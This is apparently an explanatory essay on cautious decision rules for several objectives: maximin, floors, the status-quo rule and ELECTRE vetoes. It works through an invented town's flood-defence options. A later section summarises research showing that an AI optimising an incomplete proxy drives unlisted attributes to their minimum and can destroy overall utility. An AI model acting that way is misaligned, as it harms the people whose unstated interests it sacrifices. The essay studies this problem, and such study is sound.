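# Decision rules that guard against a bad result on any objective, and what they cost in usefulness

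## Scoring options on several objectives, and what makes a rule conservative

Decision theory studies how to choose among options. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, describes the subject as starting only once the chooser has a standard of what is good or bad. In most textbook cases that standard is a single number for each outcome, but many practical choices involve several measures. A town planning its flood defences wants to save money, keep houses dry and keep the river healthy, and a scheme that helps with one may harm another. Multi-objective decision theory keeps such measures separate and studies which rule should be used to choose. Some of its rules reject any option that does badly on even one measure, however well it does on the rest. These rules guard against disasters that an overall total would hide, but they also reject schemes that most people would want built, and sometimes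 they reject every scheme.

An invented town's council has four options: build a dam, build levees (raised banks along the river), restore wetlands that soak up high water, or do nothing. An objective is a separate measure on which the council scores every option, with higher scores being better. The council starts with three objectives: net budget (income and savings less costs), flood safety and river ecology. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls the resulting grid of scores a performance matrix.

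| Option | Net budget | Flood safety | River ecology | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | +10 | +8 | −6 | 12 | −6 |
| Levees | +5 | +4 | −1 | 8 | −1 |
| Wetlands | +1 | +2 | +3 | 6 | +1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every score is a change from the status quo, which is what happens if the council does nothing, so the last row is all zeros. Conditions can still change when the council does nothing. The Scottish Government's *LHEES* guidance, for local heat and energy strategies, uses a "do nothing" baseline in which the local authority takes no action beyond what it had already planned. If the river is silting up anyway, the silt is part of the baseline and doesn't count against any scheme.

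Some options can be compared without trading one objective against another. An option dominates a second one if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The wetlands dominate doing nothing. Economists would call the move from doing nothing to wetlands a Pareto improvement, because it makes at least one objective better and none worse. In every other pair in the table, each option beats the other on at least one objective. For example, the dam beats the levees on budget and safety but loses to them on ecology.

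The most familiar rule for handling such conflicts is the weighted sum. The council multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. In symbols, if x_i(a) is the score of option a on objective i, and w_i is the weight on that objective, the rule picks the option with the largest w_1·x_1(a) + … + w_n·x_n(a). With every weight set to 1, the dam wins with 10 + 8 − 6 = 12, its 18 points for money and safety outweighing the 6 points of damage to the river. The Government Analysis Function calls methods of this kind compensatory, because good performance on some criteria may make up for poorer performance on others.

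As a partial remedy, the same guide mentions setting an absolute minimum, or floor, on each criterion. Before the analysis starts, the council eliminates any option that scores below a floor, whatever its other scores. If the council sets a floor of −2 on every objective, the dam fails on ecology. The levees and the wetlands pass, and the levees then win on the equal-weight sum, 8 to 6.

Maximin picks the option whose lowest score is highest, which is the option a with the largest min_i x_i(a). The lowest scores are −6 for the dam, −1 for the levees, +1 for the wetlands and 0 for doing nothing, so maximin picks the wetlands. The status-quo rule permits an option only if it leaves no objective worse than the status quo, so every score must be at least zero. It permits the wetlands and doing nothing, and since the wetlands dominate doing nothing, the council again chooses the wetlands. Although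 the two rules lead to the same choice here, maximin ranks all the options, while the status-quo rule only sorts them into permitted and forbidden and leaves the choice among the permitted ones to a further step.

Maximin is also called minimax. If the council records losses instead of gains, every score changes sign. The dam's largest loss is then 6, the levees' is 1, doing nothing loses 0, and the wetlands' largest "loss" is −1, a gain of one point. The wetlands have the smallest largest loss, so the rule still picks them. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* treats the two models as essentially equivalent, since multiplying by −1 turns one into the other. Hansson notes, however, that some writers use "minimax" for minimax regret, a different rule based on how far each result falls short of the best result available in the same circumstances.

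For the flood schemes, a rule is conservative if a bad score on one objective can defeat an option that the others favour, and gains on the others either cannot make up for it or must be very large to do so. Raising the weight on ecology in a weighted sum does not have the same effect in general, but it can make the wetlands win. If the weights on budget and safety stay at 1 and the weight on ecology is w, the dam totals 18 − 6w and the wetlands total 3 + 3w. The two tie at 8 points when w is 5/3, and the wetlands win when w is higher.

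No set of positive weights puts the levees first in a weighted sum. Adding four-ninths of the dam's scores to five-ninths of the wetlands' scores gives +5 on budget, about +4.7 on safety and −1 on ecology, which matches the levees' scores except that safety is slightly better. Whatever positive weights the council chooses, the levees' total is therefore lower than a weighted average of the other two totals, so at least one of those schemes must beat the levees. But the council cannot build a mixture of the dam and the wetlands, and the levees, which a floor can select, may well be the compromise that most residents would accept.

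### Why anyone would want the cautious answer

Choosing the wetlands gives up half of the dam's total. One reason to accept that loss is that the weights may be wrong. The dam wins only if a point of river ecology counts for less than 5/3 of a point of money or safety, and a council could easily misjudge its residents' priorities by that much. The University of Oxford's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the abstract of a talk on software that learns from several separate reward signals, says that combining objectives in advance is error-prone and forces people to state hypothetical preferences before they can see the actual alternatives. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues similarly argue in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* that designers sometimes cannot, or should not, reduce a problem to one objective when the software has to learn.

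Neither argument is enough to justify a conservative rule. Roijers and colleagues still assume that the user's final satisfaction is a single number, and the difficulty is writing it down early enough. A council in that position should look at the table before it fixes its weights, and it might still build the dam. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, design decision rules for artificial agents whose objectives represent different moral systems or human values. They start from the stronger premise that nobody can determine a precise conversion rate between those values. If they are right, waiting will not produce the missing weights. Their rules therefore aim to avoid strongly negative results on any objective, so that the probability of any bad outcome stays low.

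Irreversible losses strengthen the case. A council that undervalues money can save more next year, but if it undervalues the river, the fish may not come back. Hansson notes that ecosystems have reached a kind of balance that may be impossible to restore after a major disturbance, and he treats this as a reason to take unforeseen consequences seriously. A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the score should already reflect permanence, so a dead river should get −60 rather than −6. That seems right, but the decision then depends on scoring the river correctly the first time, and the river is the one objective where a mistake can't be corrected later.

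Under a weighted sum, a gain of L × (ecology weight ÷ budget weight) points on budget cancels a loss of L points on ecology, however large L is. With equal weights, a dam scoring +70, +8 and −60 would total 18 and beat every option in the table. Someone who thinks that no amount of money makes up for a dead river cannot express that view with finite weights unless the possible gains have a limit. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert write that having several objectives is attractive because each one serves as a safety objective against the pursuit of the others. River ecology can do this only if the rule stops budget gains from outweighing harm to the river.

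### A fourth objective

So far, the town has given up some benefit by being cautious, but it still gets wetlands and somewhat drier houses. Now suppose local farmers point out that levees and wetlands both take up fields, and the council adds farmland to its list of objectives.

| Option | Net budget | Flood safety | River ecology | Farmland | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | +10 | +8 | −6 | 0 | 12 | −6 |
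| Levees | +5 | +4 | −1 | −3 | 5 | −3 |
| Wetlands | +1 | +2 | +3 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equal-weight sum still picks the dam. The floor of −2 now excludes the levees as well as the dam, so that rule now picks the wetlands. Maximin picks doing nothing, because its worst score of 0 is higher than the wetlands' −1, and the status-quo rule permits nothing else. Under these last two rules, a one-point loss on farmland rules out the wetlands despite their six-point gain elsewhere, and the houses flood as before. The wetlands also no longer dominate doing nothing, so the council cannot justify them as a Pareto improvement.

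Adding an objective can never raise an option's lowest score, because the scores it already has still count. Doing nothing scores zero on every objective, including any added later, because the council measures all scores relative to it. So under maximin, a new objective can worsen a scheme's standing against the status quo but never improve it. Smith and colleagues concede that a strict maximin rule might become too inflexible with dozens of objectives.

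The central difficulty with conservative rules is that the protection they give also blocks useful options. Maximin protects the river from the dam because no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss, but for the same reason it leaves the town undefended to avoid losing one point on farmland. Any improvement on maximin has to keep much of that protection while letting the council act.

### The worst objective and the worst state of the world

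Every score in the flood tables is certain. The dam will lower the river's score by six points, and the dam's "worst case" is the objective on which it does least well. In much of the writing on maximin, "worst case" instead means the worst outcome that might occur. Hansson compares options across states of nature, the ways in which things outside the chooser's control might turn out, and defines an option's security level as its worst possible outcome across those states. Maximin picks the option with the highest security level. Hansson traces the principle to John von Neumann, who proposed it as a strategy against an intelligent opponent, and to Abraham Wald, who in 1950 extended it to games against nature, where the chooser plans as if the world were an opponent.

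One of Hansson's examples concerns three methods of storing nuclear waste, with scores that might reflect a single concern, human exposure to radiation:

| Method | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −700 | −900 |
| 3 | −20 | −50 | −110 |

Maximin picks method 1, whose worst score is −100. (Minimax regret picks method 3, which never falls more than 20 points short of the best available result, while method 1 can fall 50 short. The confusion over names can therefore change the answer.)

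The arithmetic is the same as in the flood example, but the columns are now possible states instead of objectives. Only one state will occur, whereas the dam affects every objective at once, so a town that builds it gets both the money and the damaged river. Probability therefore matters in the waste problem in a way that it does not in the flood example. A reasonable person might disregard a geological catastrophe if its chance were one in a billion, but nobody can dismiss the dam's harm to the river as improbable, because it is certain. People are cautious about states because they don't know what will happen, and about objectives because they doubt that more of one kind of good can make up for less of another. Dominance can also be defined over either states or objectives. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* defines it as doing at least as well in every contingency and better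 in at least one, which is the definition above with contingencies in place of objectives.

Real flood decisions involve both several objectives and several possible states. The levees' +4 on safety may be right for ordinary high water but far too high for a year when the river overtops them, so a full description of each scheme would be a grid, with objectives along one side and states along the other. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) names the two steps in reducing such a grid. Scalarisation turns scores on several objectives into single numbers, and robustification puts a value on a set of possible results. A council can be cautious in one step and relaxed in the other. For example, it might add up the objectives with equal weights but plan for the worst flood on record, or it might average over all likely floods but refuse any scheme that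 harms the river on average.

John Rawls's political philosophy is a well-known case where objectives and states of the world get mixed up. His difference principle requires that a society's inequalities most benefit its least advantaged members. A society's members all exist at once, so they resemble objectives more than states, and Smith and colleagues draw the same parallel when they let each objective stand for one person's preferences. But Rawls defended the principle by imagining people who choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it. To them, each place looks like a possible state of the world.

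The maximin rule and the difference principle both maximise a minimum, but Rawls eventually denied that the rule alone could justify the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* reports this denial and allows that he may earlier have given the impression that the rule led directly to the principle. On his account, the rule suits a choice in which only one alternative is acceptable and the others carry grave risks. A society that guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and beyond that maximises average welfare, carries no such risk even for its poorest members. Rawls therefore needed other arguments for preferring the difference principle, chiefly reciprocity: the better-off should not gain at the expense of the worse-off. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind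 the Veil of Ignorance* also distinguishes the principle from what it calls the Maximin Rule for Choice under Uncertainty, which values a prospect by its worst possible final outcome. Similarly, the town's council may have a good case for planning around the worst flood, but it would need a separate argument for judging each scheme by its worst objective.

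## Choosing the objectives, their scales and the baseline

A council that wants to judge each flood scheme by its worst objective must first decide which objectives to list, what units to measure them in and where to put zero on each scale. These decisions largely determine the outcome. For example, listing farmland as an objective was enough to rule out the wetlands under both maximin and the status-quo rule.

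### Every objective is a possible veto

Under a floor or the status-quo rule, an option has to pass a separate test on every objective. If it passes each test with probability p, and the results are independent, it passes the tests on all k objectives with probability p^k. When p is 0.95, that probability is 60% for 10 objectives and 8% for 50. Raising p to 0.99 increases the figure for 50 objectives only to about 60%. Having more options raises the chance that at least one passes. With 50 objectives and p at 0.95, that chance is 21% for a council with three unrelated schemes and 80% for one with twenty. But a scheme that passes all 50 tests may do so because it changes very little.

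Real objectives are often correlated. Fish numbers, insect numbers and water clarity tend to rise and fall together, so a scheme that passes one of these tests will probably pass the others. If fifty objectives form ten independent groups of five, and the objectives in each group always pass or fail together, the chance of passing every test is 60%, the same as for ten independent objectives. If all fifty pass or fail together, it is 95%. Correlation can also lower the chance of passing every test. Money and land used for one purpose are not available for another, so schemes that do well on safety may do badly on farmland. In the extreme case, where no scheme fails more than one test, the chance of passing all k tests is 1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. That gives 50% for ten objectives and zero for twenty, compared with 36% for twenty independent ones.

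ACT Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach*, guidance from the finance department of the Australian Capital Territory, tells project teams to use between five and ten criteria. If the tests are independent and p, the chance of passing each one, is 0.95, moving from five criteria to ten lowers the chance of passing them all from 77% to 60%. The guidance has teams weigh their criteria against each other, so adding a tenth only reduces the weight of the other nine, but under a conservative rule a bad result on the tenth can rule out an option that does well on the rest.

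A council can shorten its list by merging objectives, but this allows trade-offs again within each merged objective. If river ecology were split into forty objectives, one for each species, almost any digging would fail because some species would decline. If it were a single objective, a gain for herons could offset a loss of trout. Each objective therefore acts as a small weighted sum, and when the council chooses how finely to split its objectives, it also chooses which losses other gains may offset.

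Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a similar problem with software agents that lose reward for changing their surroundings. Where small actions have many distant effects, such an agent either does nothing or, if the penalty is low enough to let it act, may cause real damage. They report earlier advice to describe the world in coarser terms but doubt this is enough, because chaotic effects such as changes in the weather can show up in coarse measures too.

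### Units

With a floor of −2 on every objective, the dam fails because it scores −6 on ecology. If the ecologists switch to units ten times larger, the dam scores −0.6 and passes, though the harm to the river is the same. The council can prevent this by converting the ecology floor to −0.2 as well. This is easy to remember when the units change halfway through, but if ecology had the larger units from the start, the council may not notice the problem, because a floor of −2 on every objective looks like equal treatment.

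Changing an objective's units does not affect which options pass the status-quo rule, because multiplying scores by a positive number leaves negative scores negative. Maximin compares scores across objectives, so its ranking can change when the units of one objective change. Take the table that includes farmland, and suppose a regulator has ordered the town to build something, which rules out doing nothing. In the original units, the lowest scores are −6 for the dam, −3 for the levees and −1 for the wetlands, and maximin picks the wetlands. With ecology in the larger units, the dam's lowest score is −0.6, and maximin picks the dam.

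Maximin relies on a conversion rate, because ranking −6 on ecology below −3 on farmland assumes something about how a point of one compares with a point of the other. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley describes a version of this exchange-rate problem for competing moral objectives, such as total and average wellbeing. It remains even when they are combined with a softmin function, which gives priority to whichever is currently lowest. Smith and colleagues also accept that some relative scale is unavoidable, and they list calibration among the unsolved problems of their approach. This weakens the case for maximin that starts from the premise that nobody knows the conversion rates, although the status-quo rule can work without them.

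A common remedy is to stretch every objective onto the same range. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the UK government's manual on appraising spending, gives the best option on each criterion 100 and the worst 0, and places the rest in between. In symbols, a score x becomes 100 × (x − worst) ÷ (best − worst), and the units cancel out. The first flood table, without farmland, then looks like this:

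| Option | Net budget | Flood safety | River ecology | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Levees | 50 | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| Wetlands | 10 | 25 | 100 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 |

Maximin now picks the levees. If geologists find that the valley cannot support a dam and the council removes that option from the table, the levees become the best option on budget and safety and the worst on ecology, where their score drops to 0. The wetlands' scores become 20, 50 and 100, so maximin picks the wetlands. Removing the dam changes the winner even though the dam was not winning. Anyone who can add an option to the table may therefore be able to influence the result, even if that option has no chance of winning.

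The stretched scale also doesn't show whether an option does harm. The levees score 56 on ecology even though they damage the river. The Government Analysis Function warns against reading a zero on such a scale as "no benefit", since zero only marks the lowest of the options. For the same reason, a positive score does not mean "no harm", so nobody can apply the status-quo rule to these scores.

Stretching a scale also exaggerates small differences. The supplement describes a choice among family cars that are all about equally safe. On a stretched scale, the slightly less safe car scores 0 on safety, and maximin rates it as if it were dangerous. The supplement recommends swing weighting, which weights each criterion by how much the gap between best and worst matters. This works in a weighted sum, but under maximin it can have the opposite of the intended effect, because multiplying a score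 by a small weight makes it more likely to be the lowest. The council would instead have to apply the weight to each option's shortfall from the best score, then pick the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

The Government Analysis Function distinguishes local scales, whose ends depend on the options being compared, from global scales, whose range is fixed beforehand. A council that wants to keep its zero can divide each score by the width of a fixed range. Adding or removing schemes then doesn't change the other schemes' scores, but the width is a judgement. If the ecology range runs from −60 for a dead river to +10, a floor set a tenth of the range below zero would be −7, and the dam's −6 would pass.

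### Where to put zero

The first tables took for granted that the river would stay as it is if the council did nothing. Suppose ecologists now find that its score would fall by 2 anyway, while the schemes' results, measured from today, remain as before. Some residents remember a healthier river, 4 points above today's, and want the council to measure from that. The ecology scores depend on the choice:

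| Option | Against today's river | Against the future without action | Against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | −6 | −4 | −10 |
| Levees | −1 | +1 | −5 |
| Wetlands | +3 | +5 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −2 | 0 | −6 |

Suppose the council leaves farmland aside and forbids any score below zero. With today as the baseline, only the wetlands pass, and even doing nothing fails. With the future without action as the baseline, the levees score (+5, +4, +1) and the wetlands (+1, +2, +5). Both pass, and the levees win on the equal-weight sum, 10 to 8. With the target as the baseline, no option passes, not even the wetlands, which bring the river closest to the target. A weighted sum ranks all four options the same way under each baseline, because changing the baseline adds the same amount to every total.

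The river's current state is the easiest baseline to measure, but using it holds the council responsible for changes it did not cause. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment for the side effects of software agents, notes that using the starting state as the baseline needs no computation but counts all natural change as a side effect. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects the starting state for the same reason. A target makes sense as the baseline where the law sets a minimum, but then an improvement that falls short of the target is counted as a failure along with actual harm.

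The status-quo rule uses the future without action as its baseline, which avoids both problems but depends on a forecast. If the ecologists had predicted a fall of 6 instead of 2, the dam would score 0 on ecology and pass. A council that wants the dam therefore has a reason to prefer ecologists who predict a larger decline. The council may also be causing the decline. If the town's sewage is killing the fish, counting that loss as part of the baseline excuses it.

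Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash, so guaranteeing an outcome no worse than inaction gives little protection. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests following the road as a better default for such an agent, but adds that such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task. In the town, someone has to open the sluice gates in a storm. If "do nothing" includes leaving the gates shut, the town floods in the baseline, and almost any scheme looks safe by comparison.

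When decisions repeat, the council must also choose when the period of inaction begins. *Low impact agency* (2023) distinguishes a baseline in which the agent never acted from one in which it stops acting from now on. The first requires the council to guess how the town would have turned out without any of its decisions, and the guess gets worse every year. The second, if restarted each year, allows harm to build up. With a floor of −2, the river can lose 2 points a year and be 20 points down after ten years, although no single decision broke the rule. Restarting can also hide the harm of abandoning a project halfway. If the council knocks down an old flood wall to make room for wetlands and then restarts the baseline, the new baseline is a town with no wall, so abandoning the project counts as no loss.

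### Objectives that repeat or oppose each other

ACT Treasury warns that overlapping criteria lead to double counting. This can change which option wins a weighted sum. If the council lists river ecology twice, say as "fish" and "river life" with identical scores, the equal-weight totals in the first table become 6 for the dam, 7 for the levees and 9 for the wetlands. An exact copy has no effect on floors, maximin or the status-quo rule, because each option still passes or fails the same tests and keeps the same lowest score.

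Near-copies of an objective can do more harm than exact copies. If two survey teams measure the same fish with independent errors, a scheme that doesn't affect the fish has two chances of getting a slightly negative reading, and the status-quo rule rejects it if either reading is negative. It would still be wrong to drop every correlated objective. The supplement on appraisal advises keeping correlated criteria unless there is a clear causal link between them. Fish and flood safety, for example, might rise and fall together across the present four schemes, but a fifth might improve one and harm the other.

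Opposed objectives do more damage. Suppose anglers want a higher summer water level, boat owners want a lower one, and the council lists both as objectives. A scheme that raises the level by x scores +x on one objective and −x on the other. The status-quo rule allows no negative scores, so the pair blocks every scheme that changes the water level. Under maximin, such a scheme can never beat doing nothing, whatever else it achieves. A floor of −2 permits changes of up to 2 points either way. In an equal-weight sum, the two scores cancel, so the pair has no effect.

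Objectives that are exact opposites are easy to spot in one list, but they often come from different people at different meetings. The council can ask each group the reason for its preference. If the anglers care about fish, the ecology objective already covers their concern. If both groups would be content with a middling water level, one objective that scores highest in the middle can replace the pair. If the conflict is real, a rule that gives each side a veto will keep the water at its present level.

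### What the list leaves out

A conservative rule protects only the objectives on its list. The levees took the farmers' fields, but the table did not show this loss until the farmers spoke up. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), participants failed to name nearly half of the objectives that they later identified as relevant to them, and they considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had named. A case study of strategic decisions at a technology firm gave similar results. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an artificial agent's reward to an employment contract and argues that a perfect specification is routinely impossible, so designers should plan for gaps.

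Gaps in the list do more harm when someone searches hard for options that score well on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy for their utility that depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. Raising any attribute increases the person's utility but uses up limited resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

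Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score better, so the state would not be final.

That minimum might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for any level of utility, however low, the possible states that are at least that good form a bounded region, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Every incomplete proxy then eventually takes utility down to any given level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition holds, for example, when an attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses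 as it grows, given some further assumptions about the form of the functions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website's recommendation system. The website's owner values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the best possible state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14. In their plots, utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

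The theorems cover proxies that rise with each of their attributes. Maximin falls outside them because the lowest score may not rise when only one attribute does. Their reasoning still applies, since a designer can sacrifice something that isn't on the list and use the resources this frees to raise everything that is. The status-quo rule prevents losses only on listed objectives. While farmland was missing from the list, an engineer could have moved the levees back from the river and onto the fields until their ecology score reached zero, and the redesigned levees would have passed.

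A council choosing among four fixed schemes faces less danger than the robot's owner, since the harm cannot exceed that of the worst scheme. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risk from badly specified objectives. In the peer reviews of their paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer complained that the result depends heavily on the requirement of strict increase in every attribute.

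In one of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the robot could hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the robot would then have to keep cutting a growing tree if the tree's height was not in the proxy. Using today's river as a baseline causes the same problem, but here the problem extends to things that nobody thought to list.

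Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy as the world changes. Without further assumptions, the plan with the best worst case is to switch the robot off and gain nothing, because the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. If the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly, the person can ensure improvement by always listing in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, until the leading ones matter equally. The reviewer who brought up the tree replied that finding those attributes requires knowing the true utility function, and a person who knew it could give it to the robot directly.

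### Checks to run before applying a rule

1. Ask why each item is on the list until the answer is something people want for its own sake. The Government Analysis Function calls these fundamental objectives and separates them from the means of achieving them. If the council had listed construction spending instead of net budget, every scheme would fail the status-quo rule, including those that save money overall.

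2. Search for missing objectives before anyone scores the schemes. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found in three experiments that people produced longer lists, with no loss of quality, when they had category names to work from or when someone challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. The council should also ask the people whose land, homes and work the schemes would affect.

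3. For each pair of objectives, try to describe a scheme that improves one without harming the other. If nobody can, the pair will block every change that touches it.

4. Take note when someone asked to compare two objectives answers "it depends". The Government Analysis Function treats this as a sign that the trade-off between them varies with a third. Residents might accept a slightly poorer river if their houses stay dry but not otherwise, and a separate floor on each objective cannot express that.

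5. Write down the unit and the zero for every objective, then repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices. If the winner changes, the council should settle the units and the baseline openly before it argues about the rule.

6. Try the list on old decisions. It should reject the schemes that the town regrets and let through at least some of those that it is glad to have. If it would have blocked the sewers, the bridge and the school, the list needs work, however sensible each item looks.

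## Setting a floor under each objective

A council that doesn't trust its weights may still agree that some results are unacceptable. It sets a floor f_i under each objective i, discards any option that falls below one, and chooses among the rest. Decision theorists call this test the conjunctive rule because an option has to pass on every objective. The UK government's procedure for drawing up shortlists includes such a test. According to *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, analysts rate each option red, amber or green against a set of critical success factors and drop any option with a red rating because it fails to meet the minimum.

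Leaving farmland aside, suppose the council puts the same floor under all three objectives and then picks the highest equal-weight sum:

| Floor on every objective | Options that pass | Choice (sum) |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | All four | Dam (12) |
| −2 | Levees, wetlands, doing nothing | Levees (8) |
| −0.5 | Wetlands, doing nothing | Wetlands (6) |

If the floor is −6, the dam passes because its lowest score is exactly −6. The levees win at any floor above −6 and up to −1, so residents who disagree over whether to set it at −2 or −4 would still build the levees.

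An engineer would write the whole procedure as maximising the sum subject to the hard constraints x_i(a) ≥ f_i for every i. For a single choice among four schemes, the two descriptions give the same answer. But a hard constraint can also limit a combination of scores, or a total over many decisions, while the conjunctive rule applies to each objective of each option separately.

The conjunctive rule is also the strictest of a family of methods that compare each option with fixed norms instead of with the other options. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, describes these methods, many of which accept an option that reaches the norms on a "sufficient coalition" of criteria. For instance, a town could insist on the ecology floor but accept a scheme that misses either the budget floor or the safety floor. Under the conjunctive rule, an option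 must reach the floor on every objective, which is why a long list of objectives blocks so many options.

### Choosing among the options that pass

Maximising a sum requires weights again, but the floor limits the harm that wrong weights can do. With a floor of −2, the council cannot choose a scheme that harms the river by more than 2 points, even if its weights are badly wrong. However, anyone who can adjust the designs will tend to use up whatever the floor allows. Enlarged levees scoring +6, +5 and −2 would pass and beat the original ones by 9 to 8, so the council would get the worst result it was prepared to tolerate.

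The council could instead take the first option that passes. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon proposed this as a more realistic account of how people decide than economists' assumption that they calculate perfectly. His chooser divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory at an "aspiration level", then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take any offer at or above it. The seller would still do better with $25,000 than with $16,000, but Simon points out that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. The method also greatly reduces the work of searching. In two chess positions that Simon examined, sixteen further moves allowed about 10^24 legal continuations, but by searching for clearly won positions he had to consider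 fewer than 100 lines.

If every floor is at or below zero, doing nothing passes them all, so a town council that stops at the first acceptable option may end up doing nothing. If the council wants less flooding in houses, it has to set at least one floor above zero, such as +2 on flood safety, and accept the risk that no scheme reaches it.

Aspiration-based designs for software agents also put an upper limit on the scores the agent aims for. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give an agent a target region for its scores and have it plan so that its expected totals fall inside that region. They want to avoid the extreme or nonsensical actions that can result from maximising a badly specified measure. For example, if the town's region ran from 0 to +6 on budget, +3 to +6 on safety and −2 to +5 on ecology,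 only the levees would fall inside it.

The region must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable, but it doesn't have to be a box. For example, one edge could require ecology plus a quarter of safety to be at least zero. The levees would just pass, since −1 + 1 = 0, but a scheme that harmed the river by one point without protecting any houses would fail. Separate floors cannot make the acceptable harm to ecology depend on the gain in safety.

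Dima and colleagues' agent never combines its measures into one number, because the shape of the region sets the trade-offs. Somebody still has to choose that shape, which may take as much judgement as setting weights. The council would be foolish to refuse the dam for earning too much money, since it has only four fixed schemes and knows what each involves. An upper limit makes more sense for an agent that invents its own plans, because an extraordinary score on the listed measures may come from sacrificing something not on the list. An upper limit also leaves the agent many acceptable plans, and Dima and colleagues use that freedom to apply further safety criteria.

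### Vetoes between pairs of options

A different kind of threshold limits how far one option may fall behind another. It comes from ELECTRE, a family of French methods that Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, explains that these methods compare options two at a time and ask whether there are enough arguments to call a at least as good as b, with no essential reason to deny it. If so, a "outranks" b. In the simplest version, ELECTRE I, this takes two conditions:

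1. The objectives on which a does at least as well as b carry at least a share s of the total weight.
2. On every objective i, x_i(b) − x_i(a) ≤ v_i.

The number v_i is the veto threshold for objective i. If b beats a by more than v_i on even one objective, a cannot outrank b, even if a is better on all the others. The weights work like votes and don't set how many points on money make up for a point on ecology.

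Suppose the three objectives have equal weight, s is 0.6 and every veto threshold is 5.5. The dam beats the levees on two objectives and trails by 5 on ecology, so it outranks them. The levees beat the wetlands on two objectives and trail by 4 on ecology, so they outrank the wetlands. But the dam trails the wetlands by 9 on ecology, so the veto stops it from outranking them. The wetlands cannot outrank the dam either, because they win on only one objective. The method therefore leaves the dam and the wetlands unranked against each other, even though the dam outranks the levees and the levees outrank the wetlands.

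Bouyssou notes that gaps and breaks of this kind are normal, and that there may be no option that outranks all the others. ELECTRE I then looks for a small group of options in which no member outranks another, and at least one member outranks each option outside the group. Here the group is the dam and the wetlands, so the method drops the levee scheme, which is the compromise that a floor of −2 selects, and keeps the scheme that harms the river most.

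The veto and the floor give different results because the veto compares two options with each other, while the floor compares each option with a fixed level. If every scheme scored −6 on ecology, no veto would apply among them, but a floor of −2 would reject them all. Conversely, the veto would prevent the option of doing nothing from outranking a scheme that scored +7 on ecology, even though doing nothing does the river no harm. A veto is therefore useful for narrowing a list, but a council that wants to keep the river's ecology score from falling below some level needs a floor.

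### Floors in order of priority

When the floors on two objectives conflict, the council may want to say which matters more. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a rule called thresholded lexicographic ordering, in which the council reaches the threshold on the first objective and then improves the next. The council lists its objectives from most to least important and gives each one except the last a threshold τ_i. Any score above the threshold counts as equal to it, so the council first compares two options on min(x_1, τ_1). It moves to the second objective only if they tie, and so on down the list.

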